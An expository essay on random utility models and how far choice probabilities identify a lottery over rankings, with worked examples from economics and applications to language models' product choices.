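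Rankings may also depend on how a question presents the options, even when the menu stays the same. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) found that models were, on average, more than twice as likely to pick the premium version of a product when the prompt suggested pleasure as when it suggested practical use. Of the cues tested, calling the purchase a special treat had the largest effect, and paying with a gift card instead of from a bank account had the smallest. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) tested 17 models in more than 80,000 trials and found that ratings, prices and nudges often affected the models' choices three to ten times as strongly as they affected people's.

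Such results mean that a lottery over rankings estimated from one prompt may not fit the answers to another, unless we know how the change of prompt affects the rankings. The answers to each prompt, taken alone, could still come from such a lottery.

*Frame-dependent Random Utility* proposes a rule for such changes that some patterns of answers would still violate. In its model, each person has a fixed utility for every product, and a badge such as "best-seller" can add a bonus to it. A badge affects only the product that carries it, and the size of the bonus may differ between people and products. The badges change while all the products stay on sale.

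The paper gives an example of market shares that no population following the rule could produce, even though each badge draws buyers away from product a, as we would expect. Product a has a share of 70 percent when there are no badges, 45 percent when only one of b and c has one, and 10 percent when both do. A badge on b alone therefore draws away 25 percent of all buyers, and so does a badge on c alone. A buyer who leaves a when both have badges must prefer either b with its badge or c with its badge to a, and would also have left if only that product had one. At most 50 percent of all buyers can therefore leave when both have badges, so a must keep at least 20 percent.

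An experimenter could run the same test on a language model by moving a badge around a fixed list of watches. Chang and colleagues describe another extension that could be applied to the existing answers. It keeps the fixed rankings and adds other fixed ways of choosing, such as always taking the second most expensive option. Each way of choosing must have the same share on every menu, so the watch answers might not fit this larger model either. If they did, some of the supposed agents would be shoppers whose choices depend on the whole list, and no ranking of the 18 watches would describe them.

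## Recovering the rankings, and how far the data fix them

Thirteen of the 60 groups of moral judgments that Wasson and colleagues tested fit a lottery over rankings. When a set of answers fits one lottery, it usually fits many others, and two of these may have no ranking in common. So even if each ranking stood for an agent, we usually couldn't tell from the answers who the agents are or how often each one answers.

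With three options and data on every menu, only one lottery fits, because the polynomials give the probability of each ranking directly. Data on pairs alone narrow down the lottery much less. If choices from every pair split evenly, a lottery with half its probability on abc and half on cba fits, and so does one with half on acb and half on bca. The moral judgments were all comparisons of pairs, so when a search finds a lottery for one of those groups, many others will usually fit too.

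### Two lotteries with no ranking in common

With four options, even data on every menu may not be enough. The decision theorist Peter Fishburn published the standard example in 1998. Lottery 1 gives the rankings abcd and badc a probability of one half each. Lottery 2 does the same for abdc and bacd. The table has the pick that each ranking produces:

| Menu | Lottery 1: abcd | Lottery 1: badc | Lottery 2: abdc | Lottery 2: bacd |
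|---|---|---|---|---|
| a and b, alone or with c, d or both | a | b | a | b |
| a without b, with c, d or both | a | a | a | a |
| b without a, with c, d or both | b | b | b | b |
| c and d only | c | d | d | c |

The rows cover all 11 menus with at least two options. In every row, the two lotteries give the same choice probabilities, although they share no ranking. If each ranking is an agent, two committees with no members in common would produce the same choice probabilities.

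The answers don't determine the number of agents either. Caradonna and Turansick (2024) point out in *Identifying Restrictions on the Random Utility Model* that a lottery with a probability of one quarter on each of the four rankings also fits. So does any other weighted average of lotteries 1 and 2. The same answers could come from the two agents in lottery 1, the two in lottery 2, or all four.

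The lotteries differ only in how the preference between a and b is paired with the preference between c and d. Rankings that put a above b also put c above d in lottery 1, but put d above c in lottery 2. With equal weights on all four rankings, one preference gives no information about the other. A single choice can't reveal both preferences, because c or d is chosen only when a and b are both absent. Two choices from the same draw of the ranking could distinguish the lotteries, but choice probabilities record only one choice per draw.

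The difference can matter to the agents. Suppose someone makes two decisions for the whole committee, choosing a over b and c over d. Under lottery 1, half the members get their way on both decisions and the other half on neither. Under lottery 2, every member gets their way on exactly one. We can't tell from the choice probabilities which of these happens.

The network from Fiorini's proof shows the problem. Both lotteries send half a unit of water along each of the same eight arcs. From the full set, one stream removes a and then b, and the other removes b and then a. The streams merge at {c, d} and then split again, one removing c first and the other d. In lottery 1, the stream that removed a first goes on to remove c first, while in lottery 2 it goes on to remove d first. The flows don't show which incoming stream went where after the merge.

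Two streams can merge only after at least two options have been removed, because with fewer there is only one order of removal. They can separate again only if at least two options remain. The problem therefore requires at least four options, which also explains why it never arises with three.

### What the choice probabilities fix

Falmagne proved that two lotteries give the same choice probabilities exactly when they agree on every Block–Marschak polynomial. The data therefore fix how often each option ranks above every option in a given set and below all the others. Adding up one option's polynomials over all sets of the same size gives the probability that it takes a given place in the ranking, such as second or third. All lotteries that fit the data agree on these probabilities, and therefore on each option's average place.

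With four options, the polynomials give the probability of every possible first and second place, in order, and of every possible third and fourth place, in order. They leave open only how the top halves combine with the bottom halves. We can work out exactly how much freedom this leaves for any ranking wxyz. Let

- T = K({x, y, z}, x), the probability that w comes first and x second;
- B = K({y, z}, y), the probability that y comes third and z last;
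- M = K({y, z}, y) + K({y, z}, z), the probability that w and x take the top two places in either order.

The probability of wxyz can then be anything from max(0, T + B − M) to min(T, B). In Fishburn's example, T and B are both one half and M is 1, so the probability of abcd can be anything from 0 to one half.

Even when the data come from a chooser with a single list of scores, the probability of a ranking can vary widely. Suppose a, b, c and d have weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 under Luce's rule. For the ranking abcd, T is 0.200, B is 0.248 and M is 0.371, so its probability can be anything from 7.6 to 20 percent. The Plackett–Luce distribution gives it 13.3 percent, but other lotteries also fit, some with as few as 17 rankings and others with all 24. For a program that picks evenly at random from every menu drawn from four options, 12 rankings can be enough.

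Turansick (2021) shows in *Identification in the Random Utility Model* that this happens with every chooser who follows Luce's rule when there are at least four options. All the polynomials are positive, so streams merge and separate throughout the network. The same is true of any other model that gives every ranking a positive probability, including fixed scores with normal noise.

With more than four options, one kind of move still generates all the lotteries that fit the data. It starts with two rankings that have the same options in their first few places, but order those options differently and also order the remaining ones differently. The move exchanges their lower parts and shifts equal amounts of probability from the two old rankings to the two new ones. For example, exchanging the lower halves of abcd and badc gives abdc and bacd. Caradonna and Turansick prove that two lotteries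 fit the same data if and only if a series of these moves turns one into the other. They call the moves *Ryser swaps*, after a 1957 result about tables of zeros and ones that have the same row and column totals.

It may take several swaps to get from one lottery to another. Caradonna and Turansick start with three rankings of six options, each with a probability of one third:

1. The lottery consists of abcdef, baefcd and cdbafe.
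2. Exchanging the last four places of abcdef and baefcd gives abefcd and bacdef.
3. Exchanging the last two places of bacdef and cdbafe gives bacdfe and cdbaef.

The new lottery consists of abefcd, bacdfe and cdbaef, and shares no ranking with the old one. Equal weights on all six rankings from the two lotteries also fit the data, so the data could come from three agents, from three different agents, or from six.

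### Data that only one lottery fits

Sometimes only one lottery over rankings fits the data. Turansick proves that this happens exactly when no two paths with positive flow merge and later separate, whether or not they share arcs in between.

A researcher who has found one lottery that fits can tell from its rankings whether it is unique, without going back to the network. The lottery is unique unless two of its rankings have the same options in their first few places but order both those options and the remaining ones differently. For example, a lottery that includes the rankings abcd and badc is not unique, because both begin with a and b but they order a and b differently, and also c and d.

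Suppose that abcd and its reverse, dcba, each have probability one half. Their first two places contain different options, so no other lottery fits. Every pair splits evenly, as it would if the chooser tossed a coin. Choices from larger menus distinguish the two agents from a coin-tosser, because b is never chosen from {a, b, c}.

Whether a lottery is unique depends only on which rankings it contains, not on their probabilities. Turansick also proves that if the data fix the set of rankings, they fix the probabilities too. So if we can work out from the data who the agents are, we can also work out how often each one answers.

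His results also help in planning an experiment. If only one lottery fits for each set of four options, only one fits for the whole set. In that case, if some lottery does fit, the choices from menus of up to four options also determine the choice probabilities for every larger menu.

Adding a fifth option can sometimes resolve an ambiguity among four. Suppose the two agents in lottery 1 disagree about a new option e, so that their rankings become aebcd and badce. Their paths now meet only at the full set and the empty set, so no other lottery fits if there are data on every menu. An experimenter who suspects two agents could therefore add options on which they seem likely to disagree.

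With four or more options, a lottery can be unique only if some polynomials are exactly zero, which a finite sample can't establish. But a polynomial close to zero still narrows the set of possible lotteries. With four options, the range for the probability of wxyz is exactly as wide as the smallest of the four flows into and out of the node {y, z}. If one of those flows is at most 0.01, the range is at most one percentage point wide. A range for each ranking's probability is therefore more informative than a statement of whether the lottery is unique.

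### Choosing a lottery by convention

When many lotteries fit the data, researchers can use a rule to choose one. In *Branching-independent random utility model*, Suleymanov (2024) proposes choosing the lottery in which, once we know which options fill the first k places, the order of those options gives no information about the order of the rest. For Fishburn's data, this rule gives all four rankings equal weight.

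This is the lottery we got earlier by removing options at random in Fiorini's network, where the next step depends only on which options are left, not on the order in which the others were removed.

Lin (2026) notes in *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* that, for any complete set of choice probabilities that passes Falmagne's test, exactly one lottery of this kind fits. The rule therefore excludes no data that pass the test, and no choice probabilities could show that the chooser's tastes really are independent in this way. The lottery also gives positive probability to every ranking that has positive probability in any fitting lottery, so counting its rankings always gives the largest number of agents that the data allow. *Rational Choice Models* offers another convention, which represents the choices by a tree and also gives each random utility model exactly one representation.

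Preferring the lottery with the fewest rankings can result in a tie, though it may seem more natural. In Fishburn's example, lotteries 1 and 2 have two rankings each.

### Ruling out rankings in advance

Another way to get a unique lottery is to assume that some rankings never occur. In Fishburn's example, ruling out bacd leaves only lottery 1, and ruling out abcd leaves only lottery 2. The data are the same in both cases, so the conclusion about who the agents are depends entirely on which ranking is excluded.

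A list of permitted rankings can guarantee uniqueness only if it is short. Chambers and Turansick (2025) prove in *The limits of identification in discrete choice* that, for n options, such a list can contain at most (n − 2) · 2^(n−1) + 2 rankings. The limit is 18 of the 24 rankings of four options and 50 of the 120 rankings of five. With nine options, the list must leave out more than 99.5 percent of all rankings. For the 18 watches, it can contain at most about 2.1 million of the 6.4 quadrillion rankings.

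The limit comes from linear algebra. As in Stoye's proof, we can write each ranking as a row of ones and zeros. If a weighted sum of the rows is zero and the weights are not all zero, we can shift probability between the rankings in proportion to the weights without changing any choice probability. The choice probabilities therefore always fix the probabilities of the rankings in a list exactly when the list's rows are linearly independent, which a computer can check for any list of manageable size.

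Checking for single swaps is not enough to establish uniqueness. In Caradonna and Turansick's example of six rankings of six options, no single swap stays within the list, but two swaps in a row do, so the list doesn't guarantee uniqueness. Chambers and Turansick show that a list of cyclic rankings, such as abcd, bcda, cdab and dabc, always guarantees uniqueness. Lotteries over such rankings can produce the majority cycles that Condorcet described.

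Researchers usually prefer a restriction that they can interpret. Apesteguia, Ballester and Lu (2017), in *Single-Crossing Random Utility Models*, start from a known order of the options, such as price. They assume that we can line up the agents so that, for any two options, those who prefer the cheaper one come before those who prefer the more expensive one. At most one lottery of this kind fits any data. With n options, it contains at most n(n − 1)/2 + 1 rankings, which is 154 for the 18 watches.

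Turansick applies this *single-crossing* assumption to Fishburn's example. Suppose the options are four watches, ordered a, b, c, d from cheapest to most expensive. Lottery 1 satisfies the assumption because the agent with the ranking abcd prefers the cheaper watch in both {a, b} and {c, d}, and the other agent prefers the more expensive one in both. Under lottery 2, each agent prefers the cheaper watch in one pair and the more expensive one in the other, so we can't order the agents by their taste for more expensive watches. But if we order the watches by size, and that order is a, b, d, c, only lottery 2 satisfies the assumption. The two agents we recover therefore depend on whether the researcher orders the watches by price or by size.

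Data can contradict the single-crossing assumption. For example, if the middle-priced of three watches is sometimes chosen, the assumption requires that removing the most expensive watch shift all of its probability to the middle-priced one. Under Luce's rule, both remaining watches gain, so a single list of softmax scores never satisfies the assumption with three or more options. But data consistent with the assumption don't confirm it. In Fishburn's example, when the watches are ordered by price, lottery 2 violates single crossing but still fits the data.

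### Assuming a form for the utilities

Many models restrict the utilities instead of listing the permitted rankings. In a fixed-score noise model with a known type of noise, choices between one reference option and each of the others are enough to determine the scores, but more flexible models need more data.

An example comes from reward models, which learn from human judgments how to score a language model's replies. Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, assume that users' utilities for different replies follow a joint normal distribution. The utilities may be correlated, so that users who like one reply also tend to like another. Pairwise comparisons can't reveal these correlations. If all the replies have the same average utility, for instance, users split evenly on every pair whatever the correlations are.

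The paper proves that choices of the best of three replies determine the averages and correlations of the normal distributions, once we fix an arbitrary zero point and scale. But these distributions give every ranking a positive probability, so by Turansick's result, other lotteries fit the same choices whenever there are at least four replies. Assuming a normal distribution singles out one of these lotteries. In a mixture of several noisy score lists, the assumed form of the noise would have to single one out.

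Choices among gambles can reveal more about how tastes go together, because an experimenter can combine several prizes in one option. Gul and Pesendorfer proved in 2006 that if everyone maximises expected utility, only one distribution of preferences fits the choice probabilities for all menus of gambles. Lin gives a short proof for gambles with money prizes.

We can set the utility of the worst prize to 0 and the utility of the best to 1. If there is one prize in between, an agent's preferences depend on a single number, the utility u of that prize. The agent chooses between getting the middle prize for certain and a gamble that pays the best prize with probability t and the worst prize otherwise. The agent takes the sure prize when u is above t. By varying t, we learn how often u exceeds each value, which gives the whole distribution of u.

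With two middle prizes, we also need to know which utilities belong to the same agent. Suppose that in one pair of agents, the first values the two prizes at 0.2 and 0.6, and the second values them at 0.4 and 0.8. In another pair, the first agent values them at 0.2 and 0.8, and the second at 0.4 and 0.6. Questions about each prize separately can't distinguish the pairs. But a gamble that gives either prize with equal probability has an expected utility of 0.4 for one agent and 0.6 for the other in the first pair, and 0.5 for both agents in the second. If the agents choose between this gamble and a 45 percent chance of the best prize, the first pair splits, while both agents in the second pair choose the gamble.

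Other gambles reveal the distribution of any other weighted sum of the two utilities. By a theorem of Cramér and Wold, the distributions of all these sums determine the joint distribution of the two utilities. Recovering it this way requires choice probabilities for infinitely many pairs of gambles, so a real experiment can only approximate it.

People often violate expected utility theory, so Lin asks whether uniqueness also holds under other theories. It does if the agents are *disappointment averse*, giving extra weight to outcomes worse than the gamble's overall value. Under *weighted expected utility*, in which each prize has a weight as well as a utility, uniqueness holds with three prizes, but with four or more, different distributions can fit the same choices. Uniqueness also fails in the broader class of *betweenness* preferences, where a mixture of two gambles always ranks between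 them.

*Random Non-Expected Utility*, an earlier paper by Lin, gives an example of how it fails. Two agents agree on which gambles are better than a certain prize and which are worse, but they order the gambles within each group differently. Swapping their orderings of the worse gambles gives two new agents who together produce the same choice probabilities as the original two. This is Fishburn's example with gambles in place of a, b, c and d.

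The same paper describes choices that fit a population of expected-utility maximisers but could also come from a population with none. Gul and Pesendorfer's theorem guarantees that only one distribution of expected-utility preferences fits such choices, but it does not establish whether the agents have such preferences.

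## Other accounts that give the same probabilities

With three options and data on every menu, at most one lottery over rankings fits. Finding that lottery doesn't show that the chooser draws rankings from it. One person with fixed tastes who likes to leave things to chance can produce the same choice probabilities, and so can a crowd in which nobody has a ranking.

### Randomising on purpose

Under Luce's rule with weights of 6, 3 and 1 for a, b and c, the choice probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 can come from Gumbel noise or from a lottery over six rankings. Now take a chooser with the scores ln 6, ln 3 and 0 and no noise, who sets a probability p(x) for each option and lets a roulette wheel decide. The chooser wants a high score on average but also values variety, and so picks the probabilities that maximise

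Σ u(x) p(x) − η Σ p(x) ln p(x).

The first sum is the average score. The rest is η times the *entropy* of the probabilities, which is zero when one option is certain and largest when all are equally likely. If η is 1, always choosing a gives a total of 1.79, and an even split gives 2.06. Only probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 give the highest possible total, 2.30, with 1.40 from the average score and 0.90 from the entropy.

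To see why, let Z be the sum of exp(u(x)/η) over the menu, and let q(x) = exp(u(x)/η) / Z, which is the softmax rule. Then u(x) equals η ln q(x) + η ln Z, and the total becomes

η ln Z − η Σ p(x) ln [p(x)/q(x)].

Because ln t never exceeds t − 1, the sum we subtract is never negative, and it is zero only when p equals q. So softmax gives the best probabilities, with η as the temperature. When only a and b are available, the same calculation gives 2/3 and 1/3, as Luce's rule requires. The chooser with the wheel therefore matches the lottery on every menu, and we could not distinguish the two from any number of answers given on separate occasions.

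In a language model, the sampling software makes the random choice. The formula fits the model's one-word answers exactly, but nobody would conclude from this that the network has a taste for variety. The lottery over six rankings fits them equally well, and that fit is no better reason to conclude that the network contains six agents.

### Other kinds of noise

Noise and deliberate randomising can give the same choice probabilities for many noise distributions besides Gumbel. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2002) prove this in *On the Global Convergence of Stochastic Fictitious Play*, which studies how players learn in games. In their random utility model, each option i has a base payoff π_i plus noise. The noise may follow almost any smooth distribution and may be correlated across options, as long as it doesn't depend on the base payoffs. A single chooser who picks probabilities p_i to maximise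 Σ π_i p_i − V(p) then arrives at the same probabilities as the model, where V is a fixed function that penalises some probabilities more than others. For Gumbel noise, −V is the entropy.

The proof starts from W(π), the average payoff of the winning option, noise included. If option a's base payoff rises slightly, the chooser gains that amount when a wins and nothing otherwise, so W rises by that amount times a's choice probability. The slopes of W are therefore the choice probabilities. Let V(p) be the largest value of Σ π_i p_i − W(π) over all base payoffs. Then Σ π_i p_i − V(p) is at most W(π) for any probabilities p, and it equals W(π) when p equals the slopes of W at π, so the probabilities that maximize it are the ones the noise produces.

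Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki (2015) point out in *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility* that this theorem covers a fixed menu on which the payoffs change. A lottery over rankings has to fit many menus, so the rival account must fit them too, using the same V on each. If V could change from menu to menu, the account would fit almost any probabilities and explain nothing. We can imitate removing an option by lowering its base payoff until it is practically never chosen. If the noise has a finite average, the same V then gives the right probabilities for the smaller menu, with zero for the missing option. Suitable noise can produce any lottery that gives every ranking a positive probability, so each such lottery has a rival account with only one chooser, who uses the same V on every menu.

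The V that this argument provides may be complicated, because the cost of giving a more probability can depend on how b and c share the rest. Fudenberg and colleagues study a simpler chooser, who pays a separate cost c(p(x)) for each option and maximises

Σ [u(x) p(x) − c(p(x))].

They call this *additive perturbed utility*. Its cost function is the same for every option and every menu, so if b is more likely than c on one menu, b must be more likely than c on every menu that contains both. The chooser in our earlier example, who passed the test with three options, breaks this rule by picking b and c equally often from the full menu but b 60 percent of the time from the pair. Additive perturbed utility therefore can't fit that chooser, although a lottery over rankings can.

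Hofbauer and Sandholm, however, consider a chooser whose taste for variety takes the form Σ ln p(x) instead of entropy. They prove that with four or more options, no noise of any kind reproduces this chooser's responses to changing payoffs. The difference also appears when the menu changes. Suppose a has a score of 4, and b, c and d have scores of 0. The chooser then picks b 19.10 percent of the time from {a, b}, 17.98 percent after either c or d joins them, and 16.67 percent from all four. The polynomial K({a, b}, b) is about −0.002, and a negative value rules out every lottery over rankings. But with 2,000 answers per menu, the standard error of the estimated polynomial would be nearly nine times as large as the violation, so in practice an experimenter would mistake this chooser for a lottery over rankings.

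In *Analysis of Discrete Choice Models*, Feng, Li and Wang (2015) study the same kind of chooser as a *representative agent*, an imaginary person who picks shares on behalf of a whole population. With two options, every smooth model of this kind has a random utility equivalent. They restate Hofbauer and Sandholm's result for four or more options and give counterexamples with only three. In one, two cameras come from an obscure brand and a third from a famous one, and each camera's score depends on its good reviews. The shares follow the softmax rule, except that the obscure brand is added as a fourth entry. Its score is the average of its two cameras' scores, and they split its share equally.

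Suppose the famous camera has a score of 3 and one of the two obscure cameras has a score of 0. As the other obscure camera's score rises from −10 to 2, the share of the camera that scores 0 rises from 4.8 to 7.6 percent, because good reviews for one camera help the brand they share. Under random utility with unchanged noise, a better score for one option can't raise the share of any other. But at any one set of scores, some lottery over rankings matches the three shares, so the conflict appears only when the reviews change.

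People who randomise on purpose can also fail the test. *Deliberately Stochastic* models a chooser who mixes options that complement each other, so adding one option can make another more attractive as part of the mixture. The choices violate regularity whenever the chooser actually randomises. So passing or failing the test doesn't show whether one chooser or many produced the answers.

### Firm tastes and careless reading

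Choices can also vary because the chooser doesn't examine the options closely. Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, model someone who doesn't know the options' payoffs and can study them, but only at a cost. The chooser first decides what to find out and how carefully, then picks the option that looks best. The cost is λ times the amount of information, which they measure by how far the chooser's uncertainty falls on average, with entropy as the measure of uncertainty. If v_i is the true payoff of option i, the best strategy picks i with probability

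p_i exp(v_i/λ) / Σ_j p_j exp(v_j/λ).

Here p_i is the probability that the chooser picks i, averaged over all the payoffs that seemed possible beforehand. It is higher for options that looked promising before the chooser studied them.

Suppose the chooser knows that the payoffs are ln 6, ln 3 and 0, but not which option has which payoff. The three options look alike in advance, so the p_i are equal and cancel. If λ is 1, the chooser picks a, b and c with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The same reasoning gives 2/3 and 1/3 for a and b alone. The lottery over six rankings gives the same probabilities. Under the lottery, c is the favourite on a tenth of occasions, whereas here the chooser takes c only after misjudging it, and would always take a if studying the options took no effort.

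When the options don't look alike in advance, the choices can depart from Luce's rule. A chooser who knows that two options are identical ignores the duplicate, so adding it leaves the probabilities of the other options unchanged. A lottery over rankings can produce that pattern too. But Matějka and McKay also show that adding an option can make an existing one more likely to be chosen, which no lottery over rankings allows.

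For example, someone who hasn't checked the weather forecast can visit a museum or have a picnic. The picnic is slightly better than the museum on a dry day and worse on a wet one. The difference is too small to justify looking up the forecast, so the person always goes to the museum. Then the person gets the option of running an umbrella stall, which would make a fortune in rain but lose one in sunshine. Now the forecast is worth checking, and if the forecast is dry, the person has a picnic. Adding the stall raises the share of picnics from zero, although the person's tastes haven't changed.

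Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues (2017), in *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention*, extend the match with random utility beyond Gumbel noise to other noise distributions. They replace the entropy in the information cost with the function −V for the chosen noise distribution. Subject to one technical condition, every smooth random utility model with base payoffs and noise, including correlated noise, then has a matching model of an inattentive chooser. If two options have correlated noise, the inattentive chooser who studies one also learns something about the other. An economist who fits such a model to people's choices can therefore describe them as having varied tastes or limited attention, and the probabilities are the same under both descriptions.

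*Identification of Rational Inattention—Additive Random Utility Models* (Kristensen and Zhu, 2026) examines what researchers would have to observe to separate the two. In the model, people differ in their tastes, and getting information takes effort. Each person knows part of every option's payoff, such as its price, and is unsure about the rest. If people don't differ in ways hidden from the researcher, and the known part varies enough, the researcher can use their choices to recover even what they believed before they studied the options. With hidden differences, the researcher can recover those beliefs only by assuming that they are not too far from the truth. Kristensen and Zhu contrast their results with Wang's (2026), which assume that people's beliefs are correct and rely on cases where getting information takes almost no effort.

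In their model, the choice probabilities averaged over the payoffs a chooser considers possible are a weighted mixture of softmax rules, and the weights are that one person's beliefs. An economist would usually read the components of such a mixture as different kinds of people. A fitted mixture with three components could therefore describe three people or one person who considers three situations possible.

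### A crowd in which nobody has a ranking

The choosers so far have all had consistent scores or payoffs. *Irrational Random Utility Models* drops even that requirement. Suppose six people choose among a, b and c. Three of them prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, and the other three have the reverse cycle:

| Person | a or b | b or c | a or c | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | b | c | a |
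| 2 | a | b | c | b |
| 3 | a | b | c | c |
| 4 | b | c | a | a |
| 5 | b | c | a | b |
| 6 | b | c | a | c |

No ranking fits any of these people, because each person picks one option from all three but rejects it when the only alternative is a particular one of the others. But if we put each question to a randomly chosen member of the group, every pair splits evenly and each option gets a third of the choices from the full menu. The only lottery over rankings that gives these probabilities assigns one sixth to each ranking.

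The paper takes up a story by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa about a diner who orders chicken when the only alternative is steak, but switches to steak when frogs' legs are also on the menu, perhaps because they suggest a good kitchen. A second diner might do the reverse, switching from steak to chicken. If neither ever orders frogs' legs, just these two diners make the same choices on average as two diners with steady rankings, one who ranks chicken first and steak second and one who ranks steak first and chicken second.

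This works only because the two halves are equal. If 51 percent order chicken from each menu, the two groups add up to 102 percent of the population, so at least 2 percent must order chicken from both. Since everyone prefers chicken to frogs' legs, those people must rank chicken first.

We can apply the same count to the weights 6, 3 and 1. People choose something other than a 40 percent of the time from the full menu, 33.3 percent when b is the only rival and 14.3 percent when c is. These groups cover at most 87.6 percent of the population, even if no one is in two of them. At least 12.4 percent therefore pick a every time and must rank it first. The paper proves that this kind of count gives the exact limit, so up to 87.6 percent of a population that obeys Luce's rule with these weights could be people without rankings.

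If no ranking has a probability above one quarter, the count does not rule out a population in which nobody has a ranking. With many options, the count is much less restrictive. For any lottery over rankings of ten options, we can find a population in which nobody has a ranking and every choice probability is within about 0.1 percentage points of the lottery's.

These people need not be very erratic, however. The proof uses people who follow a ranking on every menu but one. With ten options there are 1,013 menus, so someone who departs from a ranking on one of them lacks a ranking only in a strict sense. Such a population still contains many choosers with different tastes, so it counts less against the idea of many agents than the six people in the table do.

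The paper's proof shows that any set of choice probabilities can come from a population that has the fewest people with rankings that those probabilities allow, and in which those people agree on everything except, perhaps, the order of the two worst options. So if we allow for inconsistent people, who have no ranking, choice probabilities can never prove that two agents have rankings that differ higher up. The evidence for rankings is strongest when the answers hardly vary, but then it is evidence that people agree. For example, if a gets 95 percent of the choices from each of the three menus that contain it, at least 85 percent of the population must rank a first.

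Data that fail the test can also come from a population of mostly consistent people. Suppose 98 percent of diners choose chicken over steak, 99 percent choose it when frogs' legs are also available, and everyone prefers chicken to frogs' legs. The rise from 98 to 99 percent violates regularity, yet at least 97 percent of the diners rank chicken first. So we can't infer from GPT-6 Luna's failure with the watches how many of its supposed shoppers would have to lack a fixed ranking.

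### Passing the test as a single chooser

Ok and Tserenjigmid (2023), in *Measuring Stochastic Rationality*, also object to reading a pass as a sign of one sensible chooser rather than many. They imagine a politician who tosses a coin before every statement and speaks as a firm Republican on heads and as a socialist on tails. A lottery over two rankings describes this behaviour perfectly, but most people would call the politician inconsistent.

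Their own standard is that the sets of options a person chooses often, compared with the favourite on the same menu, should be consistent across menus. They check this at every possible cutoff for "often". Luce's rule always passes, while some random utility models get the worst possible result. In data from two experiments with 26 people, they found four whose choices fitted a random utility model but violated even weak stochastic transitivity.

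A lottery that fits therefore shows only that the chooser behaves as if someone drew a ranking from a fixed lottery before each answer. To say more, we need data about which the accounts make different predictions.

### Data that would separate the accounts

One way to get such data is to change the stakes. If we double every payoff, nobody with a fixed ranking has a reason to change it. For the chooser who values entropy, doubling the scores squares the weights, from 6, 3 and 1 to 36, 9 and 1. The inattentive chooser reacts in the same way, because only the ratio of payoff to information cost matters. Making the options easier to study separates those two, since someone who already knows the payoffs has nothing to learn. Starting from 60, 30 and 10 percent, the accounts predict these shares for a, b and c:

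| Source of the variation | Payoffs doubled | Information half as costly |
|---|---|---|
| Many people with fixed rankings | 60, 30, 10 | 60, 30, 10 |
| One person who values entropy | 78, 20, 2 | 60, 30, 10 |
| One inattentive person | 78, 20, 2 | 78, 20, 2 |

A single list of scores with Gumbel noise also gives 78, 20 and 2 percent when the payoffs double, if the noise stays the same size. Changing the stakes can therefore help to distinguish many steady rankings from one noisy list of scores, which choice probabilities at constant stakes cannot do under Luce's rule. With a language model, the experimenter would have to write the larger payoffs into the prompt, and the network's scores might not double, so the predictions in the table are less secure than they are for people.

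Testing for a taste for randomising requires another experiment, in which the chooser can pay a little to let a coin decide between a and b. Someone who maximises expected utility and has just drawn a ranking would rather take the better option, while someone who values variety might pay for the coin. Fudenberg and colleagues cite experiments by Agranov and Ortoleva, among others, as evidence that people sometimes randomise deliberately. They also give another reading of their formula, in which avoiding mistakes takes effort and the chooser doesn't enjoy chance, so would have no reason to pay for the coin.

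We could also ask choosers which menu they prefer. Under random utility, extra options never make a chooser worse off, because the chooser can ignore them. Perturbed utility also allows for people who prefer a shorter menu. Several answers from any one of the six people with cyclic tastes would reveal the cycle.

### What a lottery over rankings still rules out

A lottery over rankings is still an informative description, because with data on every menu, most conceivable choosers would fail the test even with only three options. When a chooser passes, we therefore learn something definite about it, though not how it chooses.

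The lottery description also helps with prediction. Under a lottery over rankings, removing option c never lowers the share of another option. The same is true of a deliberate randomiser, an inattentive chooser or a crowd without rankings, if its choice probabilities match the lottery's both with and without c. We can therefore make this forecast without deciding which account is right. We do have to decide before forecasting the effect of changing the payoffs or giving the chooser more time to study the options.

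## Looking for a ranking that lasts across several answers

Choice probabilities don't show whether the ranking behind one answer also decides the next. To find out, we can ask two questions in one episode, such as an interview or a conversation, and record the answers as a pair. Fishburn's two lotteries have the same choice probabilities for every menu, but they give different pairs of answers when the questions are {a, b} and {c, d} and the ranking lasts for the whole episode:

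| Answers | Lottery 1 (abcd or badc), ranking lasts | Lottery 2 (abdc or bacd), ranking lasts | Either lottery, new draw for each question |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and c | 50% | 0% | 25% |
| a and d | 0% | 50% | 25% |
| b and c | 0% | 50% | 25% |
| b and d | 50% | 0% | 25% |

Such records are called *joint choice data*. The patterns in the first two columns rule out a new draw for each question, but the last column doesn't rule out a lasting ranking. If each episode begins with one of the four rankings, all equally likely, and keeps it to the end, each pair of answers also has probability one quarter. Asking {a, b} twice would distinguish a lasting ranking from new draws, because a lasting ranking gives the same answer both times, while new draws give the same answer only half the time.

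Some theories of human choice assume that a person draws a new ranking for every decision. One is the random preference theory of the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden. In *Is Preference Reversal Just Stochastic Variation?*, Braga uses it to study why many people choose a safe gamble over a risky one but put a higher price on the risky one. Suppose that half of a person's rankings make the safe gamble worth £2 and the risky one £1, and the other half make them worth £4 and £3. The safe gamble is worth more under every ranking, so the person always chooses it. But if the person draws a new ranking before pricing each gamble, the risky one gets the higher price a quarter of the time, at £3 against £2. If one ranking lasted through all three decisions, this reversal would never happen. Braga finds that some lotteries over rankings reproduce the reversals seen in experiments, but considers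 those lotteries hard to justify.

### Agreement without influence

Two answers can be correlated because one influences the other, or because something else affects both. In *Correlated choice*, Chambers, Masatlioglu and Turansick (2024) imagine two people in the same hemisphere who each choose between snow boots and flip-flops. To a researcher who doesn't record the season, each person seems to choose at random, yet both tend to pick flip-flops on the same occasions, even though neither is copying the other.

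Let p(x, y | A, B) be the probability that the first answer is x, from menu A, and the second is y, from menu B. The answers may come from two people or from one person at different times. If neither answer influences the other, the total probability of x from A can't depend on the other menu:

Σ p(x, y | A, B), summed over y in B, is the same for every menu B.

Chambers and colleagues call this condition, together with its counterpart for the second answer, *marginality*. Slides for an earlier talk, Chambers, Masatlioglu and Turansick's *Correlated Choice* (2022), give an example. Two people try to match a hidden state, high or low, and each receives a private signal about it. They choose high together 40 percent of the time, choose low together 40 percent of the time, and differ the other 20 percent. If the second person can choose only high, the first still chooses high half the time.

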